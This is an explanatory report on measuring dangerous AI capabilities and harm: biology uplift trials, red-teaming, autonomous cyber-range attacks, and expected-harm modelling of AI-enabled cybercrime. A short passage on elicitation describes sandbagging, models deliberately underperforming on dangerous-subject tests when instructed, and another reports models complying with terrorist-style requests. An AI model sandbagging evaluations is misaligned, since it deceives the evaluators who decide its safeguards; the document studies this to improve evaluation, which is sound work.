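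Evaluators also have to test whether a model's knowledge helps the people using it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. One group could use models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and the other had only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, while experts without AI scored 22.2%.

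In the study, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a large gain of about 3.4 times. The headline figure, that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Its 95% interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1. The comparison with experts is weaker because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, whereas the novices had ample time, and because just ten novices did the written and multiple-choice tasks.

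AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, where the group with AI scored 53.4% and the group without it scored 58.2%. The researchers suspect this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody needed AI to find it. If they are right, part of the help a model gives novices is in finding the right papers.

### Expert red-teaming and planning studies

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model as an attacker might and judge how dangerous its answers are. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) recommends this method for testing whether a model can generate or assess ideas for a weapon. In 2023 Anthropic reported that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models this way. The experts found that the models could sometimes give accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, though not often in most of the areas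 they studied.

Experts ask better questions than a novice would and quickly notice a wrong answer, so a worrying result shows that they can get dangerous information from the model, but not whether an untrained person could get it or use it. The exercise also does not measure uplift, because there is usually no comparison group working without AI. A reassuring result is more informative, since a model that gives experts nothing useful is unlikely to give novices more. But this holds only if the experts tried hard and used a version of the model that did not simply refuse.

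Planning studies compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Each group plans an imagined attack, and specialists grade the plans. Early results were mostly reassuring. In a 2024 RAND study, teams using one model scored slightly higher than the internet-only teams and teams using another scored slightly lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. The same year, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with access scored 0.25 points higher. These differences were also not statistically significant.

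Newer models have made a larger difference, including in the novice trial that contributed to Claude Opus 4's precautionary classification. In 2026 Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though graders considered none of the plans fully viable.

Scores for attack plans are hard to turn into a probability of success. A grader can give a plan 80% for getting four parts out of five right, but the attack would still fail if the fifth part were essential. A doubled score may mean that the model produces twice as many workable plans, or only that its unworkable plans contain fewer mistakes.

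### The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with real laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either AI and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety filters.

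The tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus that scientists use to carry genes. Participants received safety training, a goal for each task and an equipped laboratory. They got no instructions and had to work out which materials they needed. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

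The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The researchers counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) |

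### Why nine successes cannot rule out a doubling

Dividing 4/77 by 5/76 gives a ratio of 0.79, so the AI group did slightly worse. But the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

The interval is so wide because only nine people finished. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded and two fewer in the other group, the count would have been six to three and the ratio almost 2. The trial would then have seemed to show that AI doubles a novice's chances.

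Suppose that 4% of novices would succeed without AI and that AI doubles this to 8%. A trial of this size would average about three successes in the internet group and six in the AI group. By chance, however, the AI group would have four or fewer successes about 25% of the time, and the internet group would have five or more about 19% of the time. Both would happen in about one trial in 20. The result Hong and colleagues got would therefore be unlikely if AI doubled the success rate, but not unlikely enough to rule that out.

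A study's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that their trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, so it would have missed an effect of that size almost two times in three. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the tasks turned out much harder than expected. By a standard formula, a trial would need roughly 250 to 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

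The trial was large enough to exclude the effect that experts had predicted. In a companion survey, specialists and skilled forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish, a gain of 15 percentage points. The actual results make a gain of more than about seven points unlikely. AI access could still double the success rate, because doubling a rate of 4% adds only four points.

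### Signs of a smaller effect

Because so few people finished, the researchers also used a statistical model to combine results from all five tasks in the trial, including a basic skills test and a measurement task. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

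This estimate uses more of the data but is less trustworthy than the main result, because the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people had finished. It also doesn't rule out a doubling.

The AI group also did better on other measures. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In the cell-growing task, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 51 of 64 with AI completed that task, compared with 40 of 64 without it. A difference that large is unlikely to arise by chance in a single comparison, but a trial that compares many outcomes will sometimes produce one.

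The participants' records suggest why the models did not help more. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often supplied wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could interpret images. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so it is not clear that more use would have helped.

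An earlier pilot with only ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory also found a small advantage for the AI group, which could have been due to chance. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with the stronger models of 2026.

### What a laboratory trial can settle

A larger trial could show that a model gives novices substantial help with laboratory work without showing that they could carry out an attack. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project, so a real attempt would be harder in these respects. But real attackers might have more than eight weeks, practise with the models and use better tools, which would make success more likely.

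Thresholds are also hard to apply because companies define them in terms of "significant" or "meaningful" help, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there is no agreement on what this means. The estimate of 1.42 would cross the threshold if a 1.2-fold improvement counts as significant, but would fall well below it if a threefold improvement is required. The Forum recommends judging a threshold on several kinds of evidence together, but says the right combination is unclear. The Forum's members are the companies that have to make this decision, and it helped fund the Hong trial, though it had no authority over the design.

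Trials are also too slow for release decisions. A four-person team spent more than a year preparing this one, and four new leading models appeared while it was running. Cost was a smaller obstacle. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark, LAB-Bench. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are still reliable. If a trial revealed a problem after release, the company could then strengthen its safeguards. That works only for models the company still controls, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

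*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* objects that novices are the wrong people to test, because experts would reach dangerous abilities first and matter more for the worst outcomes. This objection is strong for the upper tier of company thresholds but weaker for the lower tier, which concerns novices. Righetti agrees that researchers need trials with experts, but expects them to be much harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and success is difficult to define when nobody has done the task before.

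### Simulated networks for cyberattacks

Cyber evaluators have a big advantage over those who test biological capabilities, because a model can attack a practice network by itself. This lets them test whether the model can carry out an attack, as well as the advice it gives about one.

The simplest exercises are "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness to reach a hidden piece of text. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges set by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model could complete any of them before April 2025, the paper reports. But each challenge tests one skill, while a real attack needs many in sequence.

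AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

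AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck on that range.

With only ten attempts per version, the rise from three completions to six is weak evidence of improvement. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65% for the older version and from about 26% to 88% for the newer one. If both versions really succeeded 45% of the time, a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time. The better evidence of improvement is that only the newer version solved Cooling Tower.

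Comparisons between companies' models are just as uncertain. AISI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, while Anterola and colleagues give 2 of 10, citing OpenAI's own report. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* puts the difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos on expert challenges within the margin of error. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that sceptics cite such similar results as part of their case that Anthropic exaggerated how exceptional its model was. Similar scores can't settle that argument, because both models may be dangerous.

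A single completed run proves that a model can carry out the whole simulated attack, but failed runs are much weaker evidence that it can't. A model that fails ten runs out of ten could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%, and an attacker could keep trying.

A completed run does not show that the model could defeat a well-protected organisation. The ranges start after the attacker has gained access to the network, and AISI acknowledges that they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access. One part of OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks covers reasonably well-protected targets, so success on these ranges cannot by itself show that a model meets it.

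Anterola and colleagues propose a simpler rule for every company. A model would need stronger safeguards once its completion rate on the range was distinguishable from zero, with the number of attempts and the computing budget fixed in advance. To avoid relying on one lucky run, they would require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero. However, with the interval they chose, a single success always meets that requirement. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%. That may be a sensible trigger, since one completion proves the ability, but it doesn't protect against luck as they intended.

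### Why a model's best score is a lower bound

A model's best score on a task is a lower bound on its ability, because several things can hold the score down and a better attempt might score higher.

A model's test results depend partly on its computing budget. Models process text in small pieces called tokens, and a larger allowance lets them try more approaches. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. Research cited by Anterola and colleagues found gains of up to 59% when the allowance rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. A hostile government could afford more than that.

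Elicitation, or drawing out a model's best performance, also matters. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the best model working alone scored 49.2% on a molecular biology test, while novices with access to models scored 25.3%. The novices evidently left much of the models' ability unused. METR points out that a trial with people measures the model's ability and the users' skill together, so its result could rise as users become more skilled, even if the model stays the same.

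Tools can also raise a model's score. AISI tests models with a simple scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and keep track of its work, and says a stronger one would raise success rates. In biology, specialised software might prevent some of the DNA errors that held back participants in the Hong trial. A company that tests its model without such tools can underestimate what the model will be able to do a few months later, when customers have built tools around it.

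Refusals may also hide ability. When Zhang and colleagues tested models alone on the long virology task, they scored refusals as zero. That is a fair measure of what the public can get from a model, but a misleading measure of what the model knows, which matters because somebody may find a way around its refusals.

Finally, a model may recognise a test and perform worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that models could, when instructed, score lower on questions about dangerous subjects while keeping their scores on harmless ones. A low score alone therefore cannot rule out sandbagging, although the experiment does not show that models do it without being told to. Evaluators can look for signs of it, such as a model failing easy questions but passing harder ones on the same subject.

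The lower bound applies only to the tested task. A model that takes over an undefended practice network may fail against a real company with a security team. A model can also score well because it saw the questions during training. Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found questions from two of the benchmarks posted in full online, and those questions could also be in a model's training data. A high score can therefore overstate what a model could do in the real world, even if the model could have scored higher on the same test.

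### When every model passes

Evaluators call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish them. AISI uses a set of shorter cyber tasks to estimate the length of task that models can complete reliably. In its May results, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six. AISI had capped both models at 2.5 million tokens per task, a low allowance that keeps results comparable over time. Without the cap, they succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate an upper limit on the length of task they could complete.

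Anterola and colleagues rejected another popular cyber benchmark, Cybench, as a measure of danger because the best score had reached about 93%. Whether a benchmark looks saturated can also depend on the choice of tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on a subset of CyberGym, which uses flaws found in real software, while the best published result on all 1,507 tasks was about 20%. The test setups also differed, so the gap does not reflect task difficulty alone.

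When a model saturates a test, evaluators can't use the result as evidence that the model is below a threshold, or to measure how far the model is above the test's level. They can make the test harder, as AISI plans to do with ranges that include active defenders. But they then need new human results for comparison, and models may soon saturate the new test too.

### Tests of what models are willing to share

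Capability tests do not measure what an ordinary user can get from a model on sale. A very knowledgeable model with strong safeguards may give an attacker less help than a weaker model that answers everything. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article about a new counter-terrorism benchmark, distinguishes a model's ability, which limits the help it could give, from its safeguards and disposition, which determine how much of that help it provides.

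Tech Against Terrorism (2026) launched a benchmark at the United Nations in July. The organisation tested 27 leading models with almost 2,500 single requests based on real terrorist activity. About a third of the responses gave usable help, and open models without their safety controls complied with almost every request, according to *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (Deutscher Präventionstag, 2026), a notice from a German crime-prevention body.

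The result suggests that many safeguards are unreliable, but it does not show that any model crossed a capability threshold. The organisation calls the help "uplift", but it graded responses rather than comparing people who have AI with people who have only a search engine. The average also depends on the choice of models, since including more models without safety controls would raise it. Each test was a single request, so it could miss what a persistent user might obtain over a long conversation.

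### Does any test measure the scale of harm?

None of these tests measures how many people an attack would hurt or how much economic damage it would cause. The Hong trial counted completed laboratory tasks with a harmless virus. AISI counts steps completed in a simulated company, and the score would be the same whether the company sold shoes or supplied electricity to a million homes. In a planning study, the plan may describe a large attack, but graders mainly judge whether it is accurate and complete.

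Models of expected harm are meant to fill this gap, but the tests do not provide the numbers these models need. In their cyber calculation, Anterola and colleagues let AI increase the number of attacks and the chance of success but hold the harm from each successful attack fixed. For biology, they give no value for the harm. They also note that most biological tests cover information and design, while the later, more physical stages of an attack have no agreed tests. Those later stages help determine whether an attack harms five people or 5,000.

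For cyberattacks, evaluators could measure scale fairly safely. They could simulate many linked organisations that share some software, then record how many systems a model disables and how long defenders take to restore them. NotPetya was so costly because it spread to many companies and stopped their work, so evaluators would learn more from these two measurements than from the number of attack steps the model completes. Economists could then estimate the cost of a similar outage for a hospital or a power company. The result would still depend on how closely the simulation resembled real networks.

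Nobody can run an equivalent biological test, and results that showed how to make an attack worse would themselves be dangerous. Researchers could instead study expert teams working on harmless substitutes, record the quality of each team's work as well as whether it passed, and give these results to public-health specialists who model outbreaks. Their estimates of deaths would range very widely, because deaths also depend on the disease, the response and people's behaviour.

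Evaluators could learn more about mass disruption from existing trials than they do now. A group that gets only partway can still frighten a city, so partial progress matters even when hardly anyone finishes. In the Hong trial, AI had a more consistent effect on partial progress than on completion, which the completion rates alone (5.2% and 6.6%) don't show.

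## Can disruptive and catastrophic harm be compared on one scale?

Company thresholds depend on words such as "meaningful" and "severe", and no current test measures how many people an attack would hurt or what it would cost. Some researchers therefore want to quantify the harm itself. Expected harm is the number of attempted attacks multiplied by the chance of success and the harm per success. In principle, this puts many small frauds and a rare disaster on the same scale. An effort to estimate expected harm in July 2026 produced a dollar figure for cyberattacks but none for biological attacks. Even with good estimates, two dangers with equal expected harm may not deserve the same response.

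### Limits on risk instead of ability

A risk threshold limits how likely a given amount of harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a template in which an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing X amount of damage by more than Y percentage points. British nuclear regulators already use such limits. They consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators usually have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reductions is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

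A common unit would help a company decide where to spend its safety budget. A company that uses only capability thresholds might unknowingly accept 100 times as much risk from cyberattacks as from chemical weapons. If the company sets a risk limit before it estimates the risk, it also can't decide afterwards that whatever level it finds is acceptable.

However, Koessler and colleagues do not want these estimates to decide releases yet, because there is little data from past incidents and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce a low estimate. They recommend that companies set a limit on risk, work out which model capabilities would push risk above it, and then rely mainly on tests of those capabilities. Companies would use expected harm to justify where they set the capability thresholds.

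Koessler and colleagues also want companies to state added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. A 12-month time limit suits business planning but could miss a biological weapons project that takes several years.

### How researchers build an estimate

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a method with six steps:

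1. Choose a set of representative attack scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of passing each stage, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers without AI.
4. Choose measures of AI ability, usually benchmarks, that are relevant to them.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change at different levels of AI ability.
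6. Combine the answers in a simulation.

The quantities in the second step multiply together. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten criminal groups each make 200 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $1 million:

10 × 200 × 0.05 × $1 million = $100 million a year

Doubling any of the four numbers doubles the total, so AI that only speeds criminals up can do as much harm as AI that makes them more skilled.

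In the fifth step, which is the hardest, experts assume that a given benchmark task is the most difficult one a model can solve. They then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to write a certain kind of malware. They give a best guess and a plausible range, discuss their answers and revise them. The simulation then draws values repeatedly from those ranges to produce estimates such as "a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage".

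One scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five different cybersecurity experts. They tested their human review process by secretly changing three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and noticing an altered probability is easier than estimating the correct one.

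*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion paper, applies the method to nine cyberattack scenarios. The field is still very young. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop summary, describes a few publications, including these two, as the field's methodological foundation.

### The $67.9 billion estimate for cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues used this approach to ask how much harm a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it. Their calculation rests on two formulas:

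Expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Added harm = expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI

The researchers start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. That is about 30 times the $16.6 billion that victims reported to the FBI in 2024, though many victims never report a crime and most victims worldwide would not report to the FBI. They divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack and estimate how many extra attempts AI would cause and how often those attempts would succeed.

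For phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away their passwords, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI and 20% more with it. They also assume that 12% of the extra attempts succeed and that each success costs $10,000:

16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

The table below gives the results for all ten kinds, with some combined. The number of added successes follows from the researchers' own inputs.

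| Kind of attack | Harm per success | Added successes per year | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account theft | $10,000 | 1,920,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Simple malicious software | $20,000 | 360,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Email fraud against businesses | $250,000 | 60,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against smaller firms | $550,000 | 15,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large firms | $4 million | 4,500 | $18 billion |
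| Unknown flaws used against well-protected organisations | $50 million | 1.25 | $0.06 billion |
| Attacks through a shared software supplier | $500 million | 0.35 | $0.18 billion |
| Critical infrastructure and national-scale attacks | $3 billion to $10 billion | 0.0026 | $0.01 billion |
| Total | | | about $67.9 billion |

The first four rows, mostly high-volume, low-skill crime, account for $49.65 billion, or 73% of the total. This part does not depend on the ability to take over a network from start to finish. For a model that never completed the simulated company attack, the total would still be about $49.9 billion. The total is therefore a poor indicator of the ability that cyber evaluators have worked hardest to measure.

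For large firms, the researchers assume that 60% of the extra attacks succeed, because Mythos Preview completed six of its ten attempts on the practice network. When they multiply estimates for each stage of such an attack, they get 8.4%, and they do not resolve this sevenfold difference. Using the lower figure would cut the large-firm row from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion and the total to about $52 billion.

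Another choice makes the estimate too low. The formula for added harm compares all attacks with AI to all attacks without it, but the table counts only extra attempts. If AI also gave existing criminals the higher success rates in the first five rows, added harm would be about $164 billion. Two reasonable readings of the model therefore differ by more than a factor of two, even with the same inputs.

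### How the result depends on who gets access

The researchers multiply the harm under public access by an "exposure" factor for each way of releasing the model.

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download and modify it | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone can use it through the company's service | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
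| The company's own staff only | Less than $0.01 billion |

On these figures, vetting customers prevents far more harm than filtering requests, but the researchers guessed the exposure factors without any measurements. They assume, for example, that vetting would remove 99.9% of the harm from the least skilled criminals but only 91% from the most capable state hackers, who can pose as legitimate customers.

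Anterola and colleagues compare the totals with a reference figure of $1 billion a year. To get below it, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. The total for vetted access is below $1 billion, but it would be above if the guesses were too low by a factor of just over three. The total for public access is above $1 billion even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, the low end of the estimate, because the added harm would still be $13.6 billion.

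That result is less useful than it looks, because almost any model would fail. If a model that can't complete the simulated attack adds $49.9 billion of harm a year, a $1 billion limit would rule out public access to it as well. Either companies should have withheld many ordinary models, or $1 billion is the wrong limit for a worldwide yearly total. The researchers' proposed rule depends only on results from the practice network, not on the dollar figures.

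The division of the $500 billion is also guesswork. The researchers chose the ten rows to add up to that total, and they acknowledge that this makes the large share for low-skill crime a modelling choice rather than a finding. Some rows look implausible. For example, the baseline implies 1.2 successful national-scale attacks a year at $10 billion each, or more than one NotPetya every year without any help from AI.

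Murray and colleagues argue that numbers are better than words because events can prove a number wrong. If a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and none followed, its makers would have to look for the mistake. The $67.9 billion estimate is hard to check in this way. It amounts to a rise of about 14%, which could easily go undetected when the total could be anywhere between $100 billion and $1 trillion.

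### AI's help to defenders

The estimate leaves out everything AI does for defenders. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) notes that banks already use machine learning at scale to detect fraud, and that large companies are building advanced models into their security work. The omission matters most for fraud and other low-skill crimes, because they make up most of the estimate.

Anterola and colleagues tested how much difference defensive AI could make. Preventing half of the added harm from low-skill crime would reduce the total to $43.1 billion, and preventing all of it would leave about $18.25 billion, still far above their $1 billion reference.

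This test is too narrow because it applies defensive AI only to the extra crime. Better fraud detection would also stop crimes that would have happened without AI. Cutting the original $500 billion by 13.6% would cancel the $67.9 billion increase, and a larger cut would mean AI had reduced cybercrime overall. Nobody has shown that defenders gain that much, and *Sovereign by necessity* predicts that AI will make serious attacks more frequent by reducing criminals' need for skilled labour. But without an estimate for defence, even the direction of the net effect is uncertain.

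The $500 billion includes spending on defence, so a company that buys an AI security tool adds to the measured cost of cybercrime even if the tool works.

### Annual totals and single incidents

The $1 billion reference comes from California's SB 53, which applies it to a single incident. Anterola and colleagues instead apply it to a year's expected harm from millions of incidents, and they state that exceeding it does not mean exceeding the legal threshold.

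Only two of the ten kinds of attack cost more than $1 billion per success on average, and together they contribute about $10 million of the $67.9 billion. The inputs imply roughly a 1 in 380 chance per year of one extra attack of that size. Attacks through a shared supplier average $500 million, so some of those would also pass $1 billion. Even so, almost all the harm in the estimate comes from incidents that would not count as catastrophic under SB 53.

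The legal test excludes $19 billion of phishing because no single victim loses much, while the annual total obscures the chance of a disaster by combining it with phishing losses. A regulator could turn the legal test into a risk threshold by adding a probability, such as no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a model contributes to a $1 billion incident. On the inputs above, public access to Mythos Preview would fail that test but would pass if the limit were 1 in 100.

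### Why biology has no figure

For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula with casualties in place of dollars, but they do not fill in any numbers. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that the number of attempts per year is close to zero. Nobody has observed the chance of passing every stage, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Without the kind of real attack data that can correct a cyber estimate, a wrong biological estimate could stand for decades. Researchers also have no widely accepted test that covers a whole attack and is still hard for current models.

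They do describe the rule they would use if experts estimated the stages. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards if, for example, at least 10% of simulations showed AI more than doubling an attacker's chance of success, mainly through help with the practical stages. This rule is deliberately cautious because it would apply even if most simulations showed a smaller effect.

Other researchers, as Murray and colleagues describe, have made conditional estimates. They assume that AI enables a given additional share of science undergraduates to do demanding work with pathogens, then calculate how much more likely an epidemic started by a lone attacker would become. Such an estimate can help interpret a future laboratory trial, but it still depends on a guess about how many people would attempt an attack.

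The missing figure could easily change which danger looks worse. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that value, the seven million reported deaths from COVID-19 amount to a loss of about $91 trillion. If AI added a 0.075% chance a year (about 1 in 1,300) of a similar pandemic, the expected annual loss would equal the whole $67.9 billion. At $1 million per death, the added chance would have to be about 1% a year. Nobody can currently distinguish an added chance of either size from zero. So although low-skill crime accounts for most of the cyber estimate, it may not account for most of the harm from AI-enabled attacks as a whole.

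### Two ways to lose $50 billion a year

Suppose one AI model adds 10,000 cyber incidents a year that cost $5 million each. Another adds a 1% chance each year of a single loss of $5 trillion. The expected harm is the same:

10,000 × $5 million = $50 billion

0.01 × $5 trillion = $50 billion

There is a good case for treating the two alike. The 10,000 victims are nearly certain to exist, and a policy that ignored them because each loss is modest would let a company cause unlimited harm in small amounts. People's dread of disasters may also make the rare loss seem worse than it is. Many people would still try harder to prevent the $5 trillion loss, for three main reasons.

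Losses can be harder to recover from when they happen all at once. When 10,000 firms suffer separate attacks over a year, insurers can spread the cost and repair crews can move from one firm to the next. A single disaster could overwhelm both. How concentrated the loss is matters more than its size. Economists often assume that people's welfare rises with the logarithm of their income, so each further dollar lost hurts more than the one before. Under that assumption, if everyone in the world shared a $5 trillion loss in proportion to income, the loss would be only about 2% worse than its dollar value suggests, given world output of about $120 trillion. If it all fell on a country with an output of $10 trillion, it would be about 39% worse.

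Irreversibility is a stronger reason. After the first few hundred small incidents, software makers can repair the flaw that caused them, and the AI company can restrict its model. After a catastrophe, these steps may come too late. Koessler and colleagues recommend wider safety margins for consequences that are serious and irreversible, such as deaths. A $5 trillion loss of replaceable buildings and equipment would justify less extra caution than a pandemic whose harm was valued at the same amount.

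The third reason is uncertainty. An error in the forecast of 10,000 incidents will be obvious within a year or so, but the 1% is much harder to check. Ten years without a disaster would be 90% likely if the yearly chance were 1%, 60% likely if it were 5%, and 99% likely if it were 0.1%. Across that range, the expected harm runs from $5 billion to $250 billion a year. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) warns that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give a very broad range rather than a clear line, and recommends safety margins to allow for this uncertainty.

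Uncertainty of this kind can also raise the expected harm. If 0.1%, 1% and 5% are equally likely to be right, the average chance is about 2% and the expected harm is about $102 billion, twice what a company would calculate if it used only its experts' middle estimate of 1%.

Murray and colleagues admit a related weakness in their method. Their experts estimate average losses and their uncertainty about those averages, not the full spread of possible losses. The method therefore probably understates risk where a few extreme events cause much of the damage, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling those events separately. This limitation matters for cyberattacks as well as pandemics. *Sovereign by necessity* cites a 2024 International Monetary Fund finding that the size of extreme cyber losses had quadrupled since 2017.

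### Frequency-severity curves

Industrial safety regulators often plot risk on a graph called an F/N diagram rather than reduce it to one number. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths in an accident (N), and the vertical axis shows the yearly frequency of accidents with at least that many deaths (F). Both scales rise by factors of ten. A factory's risks form a curve, which must stay below a limit set by the regulator. Many regulators draw two lines, with a zone between them where operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

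The slope of the limit shows how much worse the regulator considers one large accident than many small ones. If an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare, the regulator weighs every death equally. The Dutch nuclear rule is stricter and requires such an accident to be 100 times as rare.

| Deaths in one accident | Yearly limit if every death counts alike | Yearly limit under the Dutch rule | Expected deaths per year at the Dutch limit |
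|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 |

The two $50 billion cases show what the slope would mean for AI. The $5 trillion loss is a million times as large as a $5 million loss, and its 1% yearly chance is a million times lower than the rate of 10,000 smaller incidents a year. On a line that treats every dollar alike, a regulator who accepted one case would have to accept the other. On a line as steep as the Dutch one, a regulator who accepted the 10,000 incidents could accept at most a 1 in 100 million yearly chance of the $5 trillion loss. That limit is a million times stricter than 1%, and probably stricter than anyone could verify. A slope that works for accidents at a power station may make no sense across such a wide range of losses.

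Regulators also disagree about how much risk to accept. According to a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries. British rules for transporting dangerous substances accept a chance 1,000 times higher than the level that is unacceptable under Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels. Some of this gap may reflect what each limit covers, since a limit for one site should be stricter than a limit for a whole industry. An AI model can have users everywhere, so a limit for one model would be closer to a limit for an industry.

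A curve would suit AI-enabled attacks better than a single total, in which losses from phishing could obscure the risk of a pandemic, or the reverse. A regulator could avoid putting a price on life by using one curve for deaths and another for financial losses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) supports the general idea that risk estimates should use comparable scales but need not be combined into a single value. It also finds little guidance on how to present AI risks clearly without hiding the uncertainty.

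A curve still does not supply the missing biological data, and its right-hand end, which covers the worst attacks, would be the least certain part. Someone also has to choose the slope. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally do this, because the public bears the harm and companies have weaker incentives to protect the public. A company that set its own curve could choose one that its next model was sure to stay below.
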